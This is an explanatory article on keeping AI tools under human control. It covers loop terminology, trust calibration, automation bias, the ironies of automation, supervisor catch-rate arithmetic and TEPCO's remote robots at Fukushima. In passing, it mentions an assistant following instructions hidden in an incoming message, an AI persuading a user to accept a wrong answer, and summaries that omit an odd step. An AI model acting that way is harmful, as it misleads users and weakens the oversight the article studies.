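# Human-in-the-loop collaboration with AI tools as a way to keep AI under human control

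## Human control, trust and the difference between an AI tool and a conventional robot

In human-in-the-loop collaboration, an AI carries out a task but a person still makes the decisions. For example, a woman might ask an AI assistant to move her dentist's appointment. The assistant reads her calendar, finds two free afternoons, drafts a message to the practice and shows it to her. It sends the message only when she clicks "send". This saves her ten minutes, and she can still change the draft if it offers the afternoon of her daughter's school play.

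Many people who worry about AI, and many who sell it, hope that larger tasks can work the way this small scene does. They claim that a person can hand over work, including work too dangerous or too complex for people, and keep control of the machine that does it. An AI tool is an AI system used on these terms, where a person sets the task and keeps the power to direct, correct and stop the system. The claim is easy to believe for a dentist's appointment but much harder to judge for a robot in a radioactive building, or for software that runs thousands of commands overnight, and whether it holds depends largely on what "control" means.

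### Four powers

Control over a machine consists of four powers: setting the goal, seeing what happens, intervening in time, and undoing the result. A person can have some of these without the others.

A request leaves most things out, so she may not have full control even over setting the goal, which seems the safest of the four because nobody else types the request. "Move my appointment" doesn't specify whether she would pay a cancellation fee to get an earlier date or mind a different dentist. The software fills in those details, and she has set the goal only to the extent that its choices match the ones she would have made.

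Whether a person can see what an AI tool is doing depends on the interface, which is everything the person and the machine use to inform and direct each other, such as screens, speech, plans, prompts, alarms and stop controls. A draft message is a good interface because it is short and contains the whole action. A log of four thousand changed files is equally complete, but nobody reads it because it is too long.

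A person can prevent harm only if they notice the problem, understand it and act before the harm is done. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on industrial plants, Bainbridge (1983) argued that a person can shut a process down by hand if it can be left for several minutes while they work out what is wrong. A failure that unfolds within seconds needs a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot supply one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she held, they should not build the process. Stopping is not always safe either, since an aircraft in the air, for example, has to keep flying while somebody finds the fault.

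People tend to overlook the power to undo an action. Our patient can restore a calendar entry, but she cannot unsend a message, only follow it with an apology. A slow or inattentive supervisor does limited damage when results are reversible. When they are irreversible, as with a surgical cut, control depends entirely on the other powers.

### In, on and out of the loop

The best-known definitions of "the loop" come from the debate over weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, classified robotic weapons by their level of human involvement. With a human in the loop, the weapon selects targets and uses force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it does both by itself while an operator supervises and can override it. With a human out of the loop, it does both without any human input. Human Rights Watch (2013) compared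 these labels with the terms in the US Defense Department's directive, under which a weapon with a human on the loop is "human-supervised" but still counts as an autonomous weapon system. The same weapon can therefore be correctly described as either supervised or autonomous.

The distinction carries over to civilian tools, and the quickest way to apply it is to ask what happens if the person does nothing. In the loop, nothing happens: the draft sits there unsent. On the loop, the machine carries on. If the patient lets her assistant send messages by itself and merely glances at the outbox, she has moved from the first arrangement to the second, perhaps without noticing that she has changed anything important. (Machine-learning engineers also say "human in the loop" of people who label training data. That is a separate matter.)

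*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, introduced a finer, ten-level scale of automation that engineers still use. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 5 the computer picks an action and carries it out if the person approves. At level 10 the computer does the whole job and decides whether to tell the person. The step from level 5 to level 6 matters most here because it moves the person from in the loop to on the loop, where the computer goes ahead unless the person vetoes the action in the time allowed.

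The scale countered a popular view at the time that a system was either automated or not. Critics have complained that it doesn't help designers choose a level, though it was never meant to. A more serious worry is that one product usually operates at several levels at once. The assistant, for example, searches the calendar without asking but sends mail only with approval. The computer scientist Shneiderman (2020) rejects the idea of a single scale because it implies that more automation always means less human control. He wants designers to aim for a high degree of both. A lift, for example, is almost entirely automatic, but the passenger chooses the floor. There is a separate dispute over whether AI agents, systems that carry out many steps towards a goal by themselves, can combine the two in this way.

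### Conventional robots and AI tools

Factories have kept strong, fast, dangerous machines under control for decades, but their method mostly doesn't work for AI tools.

A conventional robot repeats programmed movements or copies an operator's movements, with no learned judgment. The current official vocabulary of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2021) defines a robot as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy" that travels, handles things or positions them. The draft revision (ISO, 2025) explains autonomy as the ability to do intended tasks based on current state and sensing, without human intervention. A remotely operated arm lacks that ability, so the draft classifies it as a "robotic device". People commonly call both machines robots, and for questions of control they are alike because neither relies on anything it has learned to turn instructions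 into movements.

An experimental arm at MIT in the late 1970s illustrates this. To have it take a nut off a bolt, the operator placed the gripper on the nut, recorded the position, and entered a list of commands. The arm then grasped the nut with a set force, turned the gripper 180 degrees, and pulled outward by a set distance. If the resisting force exceeded a set value, the nut was still on the thread, so the arm went back, let go, and turned again; otherwise, it finished. The operator could take control at any time by pulling the control stick, or halt everything with a stop button. A person had written every branch of the program and another person could read it, even though the arm's ability to cope with nuts of different tightness looks a little like judgment.

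Nobody wrote a rule that made the assistant offer Thursday. Its behaviour comes from training on a huge number of examples, and an inspector cannot find out how it will handle an unusual request by checking a line of the program.

Conventional robots and AI tools therefore also fail in different ways. Engineers can list most of what a welding arm might do wrong, because it has a fixed reach and few kinds of motion. The ISO vocabulary defines the "maximum space" that the moving parts, the tool and the workpiece can sweep through, and within it the "restricted space", with limits set by mechanical stops or other limiting devices. An assistant that handles mail could misread a date, invent a cancellation policy, attach the wrong medical letter, or follow an instruction that a stranger has hidden in an incoming message. That list could keep growing, because the assistant's reach depends on its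 permissions and network connection rather than on a physical space that engineers can mark out.

When a machine's possible failures are known, people can install safeguards once and leave them in place. The main safety standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, works this way. In the revised first part, ISO (2025) sets requirements for the robot itself, including emergency, protective and normal stops, and assumes a workplace that excludes the public and admits only working adults. The second part, as The Robot Report describes it, covers complete robot cells, their safeguarding and risk assessment. A fence around a robot keeps working without anyone's attention, but the user of an AI tool has no equivalent safeguard. Someone has to keep judging the tool's output for as long as it runs, and people do this much less reliably than a fence keeps them away from a robot.

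The 2025 revision does let people and industrial robots share space, provided the robot monitors its distance from the worker, limits its force, or moves only as the worker guides it by hand. The same revision dropped the term "collaborative robot", because ISO reasoned that only an application can be collaborative. This is sound, since an arm that is safe to bump into becomes dangerous when it holds a knife. The same reasoning applies to AI. "Human-in-the-loop" describes a particular use of a model, with a particular person, screen and amount of time, rather than the model itself.

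Even this mature ISO standard excludes medical, military and underwater robots, and service robots in places open to the public. Standards for human oversight of AI, which means monitoring a system, judging what it does and intervening when needed, are newer. Guidance from ISO/IEC (2025) was still a draft in November 2025, and BSI released *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the British text of a European standard on oversight, as a draft in July 2026. The guideline from AESIA, the Spanish AI agency, already lists the human-machine interface among its oversight measures, next to a heading on "human in/on the loop".

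Each button on a conventional robot's control panel has one meaning, which a trained operator knows. With an AI tool, a user can correct almost anything in ordinary language, including things the designer never thought of, but the instructions can be ambiguous. For example, "not so early next time" could refer to the appointment, the reminder or the message. Unlike a warning lamp, an AI tool can also persuade its user to accept a wrong answer by giving a fluent and plausible explanation of why it is right.

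A conventional robot has a body in one place, moves at a speed people can see, and can be unplugged. Many AI tools have none of these features. They act through accounts and networks, in many copies at once, and can finish a task before anyone notices.

The distinction between an AI tool and a conventional robot is less clear when AI controls the robot. Physical safeguards such as fences and stop buttons still work, but because learned software chooses the movements, the possible failures are again open-ended. For example, the arm can stay within its permitted space and speed and still pick up the wrong thing. ISO's definition does not settle how to classify such a machine, since it requires only a degree of autonomy, regardless of the source. The draft lists perception, reasoning and planning algorithms simply as technology for increasing that autonomy. In practice, an AI-driven robot needs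 both a fence around the arm and continuing supervision of the software's choices.

### Trust and reliance

During continuing supervision, people check what they doubt, since checking everything would be exhausting. A supervisor's trust therefore determines where their attention goes. The standard account of how this happens is *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, two engineers at the University of Iowa. They define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability. Calling trust an attitude distinguishes it from reliance, which is behaviour. Either can occur without the other, since a worker may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on, or doubt it but rely on it anyway because there is too much else to do.

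The goal is calibrated trust, which means relying on a system as much as its actual reliability in the situation warrants. Trust above that level, called overtrust, leads people to use automation where it fails, while trust below it leads them to leave good automation unused. Lee and See give examples of both. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automatic controllers and lost their benefits.

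Lee and See add that, besides being right on average, trust should distinguish between better and worse performance, between a machine's different functions, and between one moment and the next. An AI assistant might write faultless letters but fail to identify which appointments its user would never move. A user who places the same moderate trust in everything the assistant does will then trust it too little with letters and too much with the calendar.

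Trust in automation can rest on its performance (what it has done so far), its process (how it works) or its purpose (what its designers made it for). Trust that rests on only one of these tends to be fragile. This is a problem for AI tools because few users can examine the process, so they rely on the track record. It takes a long track record to learn about rare failures. Someone who has used a tool a hundred times without trouble can rule out, at 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 3%, which may be enough for a task like sending invitations.

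The case for telling people to be more suspicious of automation is weaker than it may seem. Lee and See report an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993) in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4% of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, compared with 18.7% for low scorers. They tentatively suggest that trusting people adjust better to what they see. This is a single surprising result, too little to base a training course on, but it suggests that a wary person is not necessarily a good supervisor.

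The best-documented failure of human supervision is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other available evidence shows it to be wrong. Psychologists distinguish errors of commission, in which the person follows bad advice, from errors of omission, in which the person misses a problem because they were counting on the machine to alert them. In one cockpit experiment, every pilot who received a false automated instruction to shut off an engine did so, although the same pilots insisted in interviews that they would never shut down an engine on such an alert alone. People's accounts of their own vigilance appear to be unreliable, so the trials that measured doctors' reliance on AI advice are better evidence than surveys of it. Adding a second person does not obviously help, since teams did no better than people working alone when automated devices failed to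 detect a problem.

### Trust in both directions

Writers on human-machine teams often ask for "mutual trust". For the person, this means calibration, or matching trust to the machine's reliability. Software has no attitude towards its user, so "trust" on the machine's side means a rule, written or learned, for when to act, stop and ask, warn, or give way.

Roboticists who design machines that trade control with people have described how a good rule for handing over control would work. The robot operates alone until it reaches a step that needs a person, then notifies the person and waits in a safe state until they are ready. It also stops for help when the situation differs from the expected one, even if the plan had no human step there. The second requirement is harder to meet because the software has to detect that it cannot handle the situation, and in situations where it makes errors,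 its estimate of its own chances of success is often wrong too.

The rule can make the software ask for approval too often or too seldom, much as a person can trust a machine too little or too much. If it asks too often, the person develops approval fatigue and pays less attention after approving many harmless requests. If it asks too seldom, the person learns of mistakes only afterwards. The software also shouldn't always give way, because people make mistakes too. Bainbridge counts simple hardware interlocks among the ways a machine can counteract human mistakes. For example, an interlock that keeps a pressurised vessel shut rightly overrules its operator. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the person keeps control. A tolerable compromise is to let the machine warn freely but refuse only in narrow cases that people have fixed in advance.

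Lee and See quote the sociologist Bernard Barber's distinction between trusting someone to perform a role competently and trusting them to honour an obligation to put others' interests above their own. Some readers will object to applying the word "trust" to machines at all. We rely on a shelf but don't feel betrayed if it collapses, and on this view trust belongs only between parties who can owe each other something. The objection is right about obligation, because a machine can be competent but cannot owe anyone a duty. That obligation falls on the people who build, sell and deploy the machine. If our patient wonders whether her assistant steers her towards clinics that pay to be recommended, she is asking about a company. For everything else, the trust she needs to supervise the assistant is trust in its competence.

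Research on teams of people and software agents has settled on three things an interface must provide. Observability means that the person can see the machine's status, what it is about to do and what information it is working from. Predictability means that the person can foresee its behaviour well enough to plan around it. Directability means that the person can change its course. Observability and predictability together give a supervisor situation awareness, which is knowing what is going on, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Predictability also lets a person start to intervene before something happens. None of the three helps to undo an action. Whether that is possible depends on the action, and a designer has to provide for it separately, with backups, delays before sending, or trial runs.

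Displaying more information does not always make a system more observable. Bainbridge noted that in a plant with many control loops, "a proliferation of flashing red lights will confuse rather than help". AI tools have a newer version of this problem, because a written account of the software's actions is useful only if it matches what the software did. If a tidy summary leaves out the one odd step, the supervisor is worse off despite feeling better informed.

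### The ironies of automation

All this assumes a supervisor who is alert, skilled and up to date. Bainbridge's paper explains why automation tends to leave supervisors without these qualities. She used "irony" to mean a combination of circumstances whose result is the direct opposite of what one would expect. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) narrow this to a solution that makes its own problem bigger. They extend the criticism from automation to training, procedures and design, the remedies engineers use when operators fail.

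She starts with the designer, who regards the operator as unreliable and automates whatever they can. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate. The two that matter are checking that the automatic system works and taking over when it doesn't.

Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced plant operator moves a process to a new setting with few actions and no overshoot, while a novice makes it oscillate around the target. Someone who has spent years monitoring automatic control may have become a novice again, yet they have to take over when something has broken and the process calls for more skill than usual. They also lack the current mental picture of the plant that working operators have. Under manual control, operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build up that picture, but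 a monitor who suddenly has to act doesn't have that time. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her time relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that later generations would not have those skills.

Monitoring an automated system is also difficult for people. Vigilance experiments going back to the 1940s had shown that when very little happens on a display, even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on it for more than about half an hour. Designers can add an alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Operators can be made to write a log, but they may copy down numbers without taking them in. The deepest difficulty is that the computer got the job because it decides better or faster than the person who now has to certify its decisions. That person cannot check each decision in real time and can at best judge whether the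 results look acceptable. If the designers brought in the computer because human judgment was inadequate, it is unclear how far that same judgment can be relied on to check the results. Bainbridge concluded that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task".

Good automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. Two years after Bainbridge's paper, a China Airlines jet lost power in one engine, and the autopilot held the aircraft level by lowering the left wing, which hid the problem from the crew. When they disengaged the autopilot, the plane rolled to the right and went into a steep descent that badly damaged it. Bainbridge had asked for automatic systems to fail obviously. Failures in AI tools tend to be hard to notice, because wrong answers are as well written as right ones.

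Bainbridge's argument about chemical plants in "Ironies of Automation" (1983) applies only partly to AI tools. The half-hour limit on attention concerns watching a display on which little happens, whereas someone reading a series of drafts has something to do at every step. A user can also ask an AI tool for its reasons, which no plant operator could do with a controller in 1983, and some products of AI are much easier to check than to make. The points about fading skill and misplaced confidence apply fully, because these problems arise when a person has little practice and few failures to learn from, and a better tool creates both conditions. For this reason, the paper's last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may require the greatest spending on training that person.

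### How much gets through

A little arithmetic shows what is at stake. Suppose a share e of a machine's actions is harmful, and the supervisor catches a share d of those. Then the share of all actions that are harmful and get through is

e(1 − d).

If an AI tool takes 1,000 actions with e = 1%, 10 of them are harmful. A supervisor with d = 90% stops 9 of the 10, while a supervisor with d = 10% stops only 1. The two supervisors may have the same job title and click the same button, and an organisation chart would show a human in the loop in both cases.

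Supervisors also block harmless actions. Suppose 10 of 1,000 actions are harmful and the supervisor wrongly stops 5% of the other 990, or about 50. If they catch 90% of the harmful actions, they make 9 useful stops and 50 needless ones, so checking is worthwhile only if a harmful action does more than about five and a half times as much harm as a needless block. If they catch only 10%, they make one useful stop, and the harmful action has to be about fifty times as bad. Checking also takes time, nearly three hours for 1,000 actions at ten seconds each. A supervisor can avoid needless blocks by approving everything, and people drift towards doing so under pressure of work.

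The supervisor's d tends to fall as engineers reduce e, so d is not a fixed quality of the supervisor. Several causes add to this effect, and Bainbridge gives two of them: people's attention lapses when little happens, and they lose skills they don't use.

Even a perfectly rational supervisor has to consider how common harm is when deciding whether a suspicious-looking action is harmful. At e = 1%, the odds against harm are 99 to 1 before the supervisor examines the action; at 0.1%, they are 999 to 1. The evidence must then be about ten times as strong to justify the same interruption, so the supervisor rightly lets more doubtful cases pass, some of them harmful.

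The mix of errors changes as well. If 8 of the 10 harmful actions are crude and 2 are subtle, a supervisor who catches all the crude ones and half of the subtle ones catches 9 of the 10. If the next version of the machine no longer makes crude errors, the same supervisor, just as alert, catches only 1 in 2.

Together, these effects can cancel most of an improvement. If the machine becomes ten times as reliable, with e falling from 1% to 0.1%, but d falls from 90% to 10%, the number of harmful actions that get through per thousand falls only from 1 to 0.9. If the owners then give the machine ten times as much work, as owners usually do, 9 harmful actions get through where 1 did before. These figures are invented, but researchers have measured catch rates for people who approve coding agents' commands, and the formula works with any values.

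Planting false alarms or deliberate errors could keep people alert, but Bainbridge thought it a mistake to raise the failure rate artificially, because operators would stop trusting the system. Showing the supervisor fewer actions is more promising. Suppose software picks out the 50 riskiest of the 1,000 actions, and these include 8 of the 10 harmful ones. About one in six of the actions the person sees is then harmful, and there is time to check each one properly. If d recovers to 90% on those 50, the person stops 7 harmful actions on average and about 3 get through, compared with 9 when an inattentive supervisor reviews all 1,000. Two of those 3 get through because the software did not flag them, so the person could not have caught them by checking more carefully.

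## Robots in radioactive buildings: from remote control to AI

The strongest reason to give a task to a machine is that it would be dangerous for a person. In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami damaged the cooling system at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and the fuel in three reactors melted. About 880 tons of radioactive debris remain inside them, according to ABC News' *A glitch halts again Telesco the robot's attempt to get a sample*. The plant's operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), has to remove it.

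People cannot work inside the melted-down reactors at Fukushima because the radiation is too high. In April 2026 TEPCO published its first radiation measurements from inside one of them (Xinhua, *'Extremely high' radiation inside Fukushima nuclear plant's reactor*, 2026). The highest figures for Unit 2 were about 15 to 70 grays per hour (TEPCO, 2026). At those rates, a person would take 4 to 20 minutes to receive a whole-body dose of about 5 grays, which kills roughly half of people if untreated. After the 1986 Chernobyl accident, people did explore the ruined reactor at first, because the early robots were fragile and got stuck (Posch, *The Chernobyl NPP And Forty Years Of Robots For High Radiation Environments*, 2026).

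TEPCO has so far relied on conventional robots to reach the debris in Unit 2, so its attempts show how distance alone, without AI, affects human control.

### Five pipes in the wrong order

TEPCO planned to take its first few grams of debris from Unit 2 in August 2024. World Nuclear News' *Fuel debris sample extracted from Fukushima Daiichi reactor* describes the tool as a telescopic device that could extend up to 22 metres and had a gripper. Workers were to push it through an existing opening in the containment vessel, the shell around the reactor, by joining five numbered pipes behind it. On the morning of 22 August, about an hour into the work, a final check on site showed that the first pipe was the wrong one, and TEPCO stopped.

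TEPCO traced the mistake to late July in *Causes and Countermeasures for Suspension of Unit 2 PCV Fuel Debris Trial* (2024). The contractors who carried the pipes through the building wore full face masks and protective suits, and the radiation along their route reached 4 millisieverts per hour. At that rate a worker would reach 20 millisieverts, the yearly average that Japanese rules allow, in five hours. On 27 July the contractors neared their planned dose for the day with one pipe still in another part of the building. Anxious to leave, they reported that all five were in place. Their manager believed them and did not go to look because of the radiation. The next day he found a pipe missing and fetched it without reading its number. He thought it was number 2, but it was number 1, and it ended up in fourth position. TEPCO's staff confirmed that a cable ran through the pipes but did not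 check their order, because in training the order had always been right.

Nobody in the remote operations room could have caught this, because the operators could not see the numbers. The manager had a good reason not to look, since looking meant more exposure to radiation. Remote control protects the operator, but other people still have to install and repair the machine, and they work in a hurry, wearing masks that make labels hard to read. TEPCO responded with extra markings on the pipes, checks by its own staff, and a review of training that now included the carrying work.

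### Losing sight of the gripper

On 17 September 2024 the device was inside the containment vessel and nearly ready to pick up debris when two of its four cameras failed. The monitors in the remote operations room showed only a test pattern of coloured bars. According to TEPCO's *The status of Unit 2 fuel debris trial retrieval* (2024), one of the failed cameras was aimed at the gripper and the other was at the end of the arm. The two cameras further back still worked, but operators could not use them to guide the gripper to a pebble, so TEPCO suspended the operation.

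Engineers swapped the connections and found that the wiring to the operations room was sound. In *Replacing the Cameras for the Unit 2 Fuel Debris Trial Retrieval* (2024), TEPCO named radiation as a probable cause. Its staff pulled the device back to where radiation was lower, switched the cameras off and on, and later tried a higher voltage, but the pictures did not return. People would have to replace the cameras by hand through a side hatch. TEPCO used a mock-up to test whether they could do this while wearing cotton gloves under three layers of rubber gloves. TEPCO reported in *Completion of the replacement of cameras* (2024) that both new cameras were sending pictures by 18 October.

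The operators had lost only one of the four powers of control, the power to see. The failure delayed the work by six weeks but did no harm, because the debris stays where it is and the device can safely be left idle. This easily meets Bainbridge's condition for human intervention, that people can leave the process alone for several minutes while they work out what is wrong. Few of the tasks that people want to give to AI can be interrupted for so long without harm.

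The operators finally gripped a piece of debris on 30 October, in a session of just over two and a half hours described in TEPCO's *Recommencement of the Unit 2 Fuel Debris Trial Retrieval* (2024). The slow pace also let TEPCO decide in advance how much radiation was too much, so nobody had to make that judgement after months of delay, with the sample in hand. Staff could take the sample out only if it gave off less than 24 millisieverts per hour at a distance of 20 centimetres. It passed on 6 November, and staff finished the retrieval the next day, according to TEPCO's *Completion of fuel debris trial retrieval from Unit 2* (2024).

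For the second attempt, in April 2025, the operators had to lower the gripper through a hole in a platform. Earlier photographs showed a metal grating around the hole, but its outline was visible only where light reflected off it, and TEPCO thought it might block almost half the opening. According to TEPCO's *Completion of Fuel Debris Grasping Work* (2025), the operators established at 10:00 that they could get through, had a piece at 10:52, and had the device back at its starting position at 11:38. The piece weighed about 0.187 grams and measured about 5 by 4 millimetres, according to *Decommissioning of Fukushima Daiichi NPS* (2025) from Japan's economy ministry, METI. The ministry also noted that the first sample was full of small voids and liable to crumble. An operator working remotely can't feel such a piece start to crumble and has to infer it from the picture on a screen.

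Jiji Press' *TEPCO Begins Probe inside Meltdown-Hit Fukushima Reactor* (2026) reported that the two samples weighed about 0.9 grams in total. That is roughly a billionth of the debris.

### An arm that runs rehearsed movements

On 2 October 2026 TEPCO sent a larger machine into Unit 2, a robotic arm about 22 metres long and weighing 4.6 tons. The deployment followed four postponements, according to Iwaki Minpo's *福島第一原発２号機 新装置「ロボットアーム」で内部調査を開始* (2026). Workers had to adjust the position of the earlier telescopic device by hand on site, but operators run the new arm entirely from a remote room, using movement programs that engineers tested on full-size copies of the opening. According to TEPCO's *Unit 2 PCV Internal Investigation* report of July 2026, the operator moves the arm with a mouse while checking the program, the joint angles and the speed. The screens show camera pictures and a virtual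 model of the surroundings built from three-dimensional scans. The gap around the arm as it passes through the opening is only 10 to 20 millimetres, which makes a tested program more attractive than steering by hand.

In radiation tests, the new arm's cameras fell short of the manufacturer's specification, so engineers replaced the most exposed ones with a type they had used before. Even these cannot withstand the whole planned dose, so a remotely controlled two-armed manipulator in the arm's metal enclosure will replace them as needed. TEPCO also confirmed in a test that operators could use the control program and the virtual model to bring the arm back even if every camera failed. If the pictures are too poor for precise work such as cutting or gripping, TEPCO plans to withdraw the arm and change the cameras.

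The company's list of foreseeable failures shows how engineers control a machine when they can identify its possible faults in advance. Operators watch the electric current in the motors for signs of wear, so they can withdraw the arm before it breaks. If the tip fails, they will cut it off and recover the rest. According to TEPCO's April 2026 report on the same project, engineers sprayed water inside the enclosure because they expected condensation there. The water seeped into a connector and interrupted communications, so they sealed the connector.

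In summer 2026, a function check before the arm entered the reactor found that the brake on one joint would not open. A permanent magnet keeps each joint's brake closed, and opening it takes electric power, so the joint holds its position if the power fails. Holding still is usually the safest thing an arm can do, but a brake that jams inside the vessel could leave more than four tons of machinery stuck in the opening. The valve to the reactor was closed during the check, so TEPCO could decide calmly that the motor needed replacing.

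Operators are now cutting away rails and cables with high-pressure water and mapping the interior. TEPCO expects to collect several grams of debris with the arm in 2027.

### Three ways to cut a pipe

Suppose a robot has to cut a metre of contaminated pipe from a wall and lift it into a container. Engineers can divide the work between the operator and the robot in three main ways.

In direct remote control, the operator moves a joystick or a pair of handles and the arm copies the movement. The operator chooses everything, including how hard to press the saw. Delay is the great enemy of this arrangement. If the arm moves at speed v, the distance it travels between the moment something goes wrong and the moment it obeys a command to stop is

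v × (picture delay + reaction time + command delay).

If the signal takes a quarter of a second each way and the operator takes half a second to react, an arm moving at 20 millimetres per second travels 20 millimetres before it responds, as much as the widest gap around TEPCO's arm in the opening. Moving at a quarter of the speed reduces this to 5 millimetres, but the job then takes four times as long. TEPCO's cameras sent their pictures over a fibre-optic cable, so signal delay was probably a minor problem there. Poor camera views cause the most trouble in this scheme because the operator has to judge depth, angle and pressure from flat pictures, without hearing the saw or feeling the metal. If the signal fails, the arm gets no further instructions, so it should stop the saw and keep hold of the pipe.

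Shared autonomy divides control of a single movement between the operator and the software. The operator steers towards a pipe, and the software works out which pipe the operator probably means, lines up the saw and limits the force. Delay matters less because these fine corrections happen at the robot. If the view is poor, the software may pick the neighbouring pipe and pull the saw gently towards it. The operator then has to notice that the arm is resisting and understand why, which is hard if the screen does not show which pipe the software has selected. Designers also have to decide whether the robot should finish the cut if the signal fails halfway through, or stop and leave the pipe hanging by a strip of metal.

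With supervised autonomy, the software plans the whole job from a scan, including where to cut and grip the pipe and how to carry it to the container. The operator then approves or changes the plan. The operator is in the loop until approval, then on the loop with a stop button while the robot works. Delay hardly affects the approval, since a plan can wait for an hour, but it makes the stop button slower. When views are poor, the main danger is that the operator approves a neat drawing based on an old or incomplete scan. If the scanner missed a bracket, the operator won't see it in the drawing either. If the signal fails during the work, nobody is supervising the robot, so the approved plan needs points where the robot pauses unless it receives a signal from the operator.

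As in this last scheme, people examine the movements of TEPCO's arm before they happen. But engineers wrote and tested the arm's programs beforehand, whereas a planner with learned software could produce a new plan for each pipe.

In every scheme, some responses have to be automatic. An object that slips from the gripper falls one metre in about 0.45 seconds, well before the operator in the example could react, so the gripper has to tighten by itself. As a rule, the robot should act without waiting when harm would occur before a person's command could reach it, and its response should be as small as possible, such as stopping, holding or backing off a little. Choosing a different pipe to cut can wait for the operator.

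However, radiation keeps damaging cameras while an arm sits still, and TEPCO lengthened its daily work periods partly to reduce the arm's time inside the vessel.

### What happens when people try these schemes

Three studies from 2026 compared versions of them, though none took place in a nuclear plant. The closest in kind, *A human-in-the-loop Control Paradigm for Construction Robotics*, tested a two-armed robot on three tasks, including drilling, under direct remote control, in a semi-automatic mode and fully automatically. In the semi-automatic mode, the operator identified the target and made the coarse movements, and the robot did the steps that needed precision. Direct remote control rarely succeeded when the two arms had to work together. The semi-automatic mode succeeded more often and took less time, and full automation did best.

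That ranking comes from a calibrated laboratory, where the automatic mode followed fixed rules under conditions the researchers had defined in advance. They measured workload separately from the division of labour by asking participants in the drilling task to rate factors such as mental demand, effort and frustration. This was sensible because an operator who carries out fewer steps may still have to watch all of them.

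Full automation did much worse in *SAPS* (2026), a study of shared autonomy with learned software. Its system blends the operator's commands with those of a pretrained AI model that generates the robot's movements. Fourteen people used it in simulation, and thirteen of them also used it with a real arm. In both settings, people using shared control completed significantly more tasks than the AI model did alone. With the real arm, shared control also outperformed direct remote control. Operators had to intervene for less than half of the task time.

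The two results are compatible. Fixed rules work well when the scene is exactly as the programmer expected. A learned model can attempt a wider range of scenes, but it makes mistakes that a person can correct. Fixed rules are poorly suited to the inside of a melted reactor because nobody fully knows what it looks like. This favours shared control, at least until learned models become much more reliable in unfamiliar places.

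The interface also affects whether people want help from the software at all. In *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026), 25 people from a university campus used a joystick to have a robot shelve and sort objects, while the software predicted what they intended. Some versions gave visual or auditory feedback, and in each task 22 people preferred one of these. The other three preferred either direct remote control (one for shelving, two for sorting) or shared autonomy without feedback (two for shelving, one for sorting).

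Some of that majority comes from there being several kinds of feedback to choose from. Preference is also different from calibrated trust, because people can like a display that makes them too confident. Still, the result fits the pipe example, where an operator who cannot see which pipe the software has selected has little chance of correcting a wrong choice. These studies leave open how operators manage after months of routine or with half their cameras gone, and nuclear operators will have to cope with both.

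### From remote control to physical AI

Remote control is in everyday use at Fukushima, and not only for debris. Jiji Press' *N-Fuel Removal from Fukushima No. 2 Reactor Pool Begins* (2026) reported that TEPCO began to empty the spent fuel pool of Unit 2 with a remotely controlled crane in June 2026. The pool holds 587 spent fuel assemblies and 28 unused ones, and TEPCO is moving the unused ones first because an accident with them would be less serious. This order is a good way to build calibrated trust, because the operators learn how the crane behaves before they move the more dangerous spent fuel.

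The only usable opening into Unit 3 is about 140 millimetres wide, according to TEPCO's *Unit 3 PCV Internal Investigation (non-submerged area) using Micro-drones* (2026), so the company sent in very small camera drones in March 2026. Xinhua's *日本福岛核事故反应堆压力容器底部存在约3米大洞* (2026) reports that a three-dimensional reconstruction from their pictures revealed a hole up to about 3 metres across in the bottom of the reactor vessel. TEPCO plans to begin large-scale removal of fuel debris from that reactor in fiscal 2037 at the earliest.

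A newer interface for planning such work, an immersive room, opened in Britain in August 2026. It is at a robotics centre in Whitehaven, West Cumbria, near Sellafield, a large nuclear site that is being dismantled. Inside a 360-degree display, up to ten people can walk through a digital copy of a building and see live pictures from robots on site (World Nuclear News, *Immersive environment to accelerate UK nuclear decommissioning*, 2026). The room should help teams avoid the kind of mistake that TEPCO's contractors made, because people can practise and discuss a route without receiving a radiation dose. Its builders forecast that it will cut the time workers spend in hazardous places by up to 40%. Like any scan, the digital copy can be out of date, so a team may rehearse for a room that has since changed.

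AI control of the Fukushima robots is still a plan. In late August 2026, Nikkei reported that Japan's government and TEPCO would set up a consortium on it (in English as Ida, 2026, *AI robots and drones to assist in Fukushima nuclear plant cleanup*). According to Kim's summary (김, 2026, *日 후쿠시마 원전 폐로에 'AI 로봇' 투입*), the consortium was to start within the year and discuss uses of "physical AI", meaning AI that controls a robot autonomously. AI start-ups, manufacturers and universities were expected to join. The candidate machines include drones that survey buildings, robots that collect data, and arms that cut and remove pipes. The economy ministry intended to budget about 400 billion yen for related work.

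The argument for AI is that the job is too large, and the site too poorly known, for current methods. Operators cannot remove 880 tons of debris in fingernail-sized pieces, and engineers cannot write and rehearse a program for every twisted pipe. TEPCO's present method also depends on full-size copies, and nobody can build an accurate copy of a place that people have viewed only through a few small drones. Learned software might handle shapes that no programmer foresaw.

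But the same ignorance makes such software hard to test. Engineers can try it on thousands of imitation pipes and still not know how it will handle real ones when cameras fail and debris crumbles. The surveying robots are the easier place to begin, because another flight can correct a bad map, while a cut through the wrong pipe is permanent. Before a cutting arm starts its saw, the operator should at least see on a fresh scan which pipe the software has chosen, and approve it.

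## A surgical robot that takes spoken corrections

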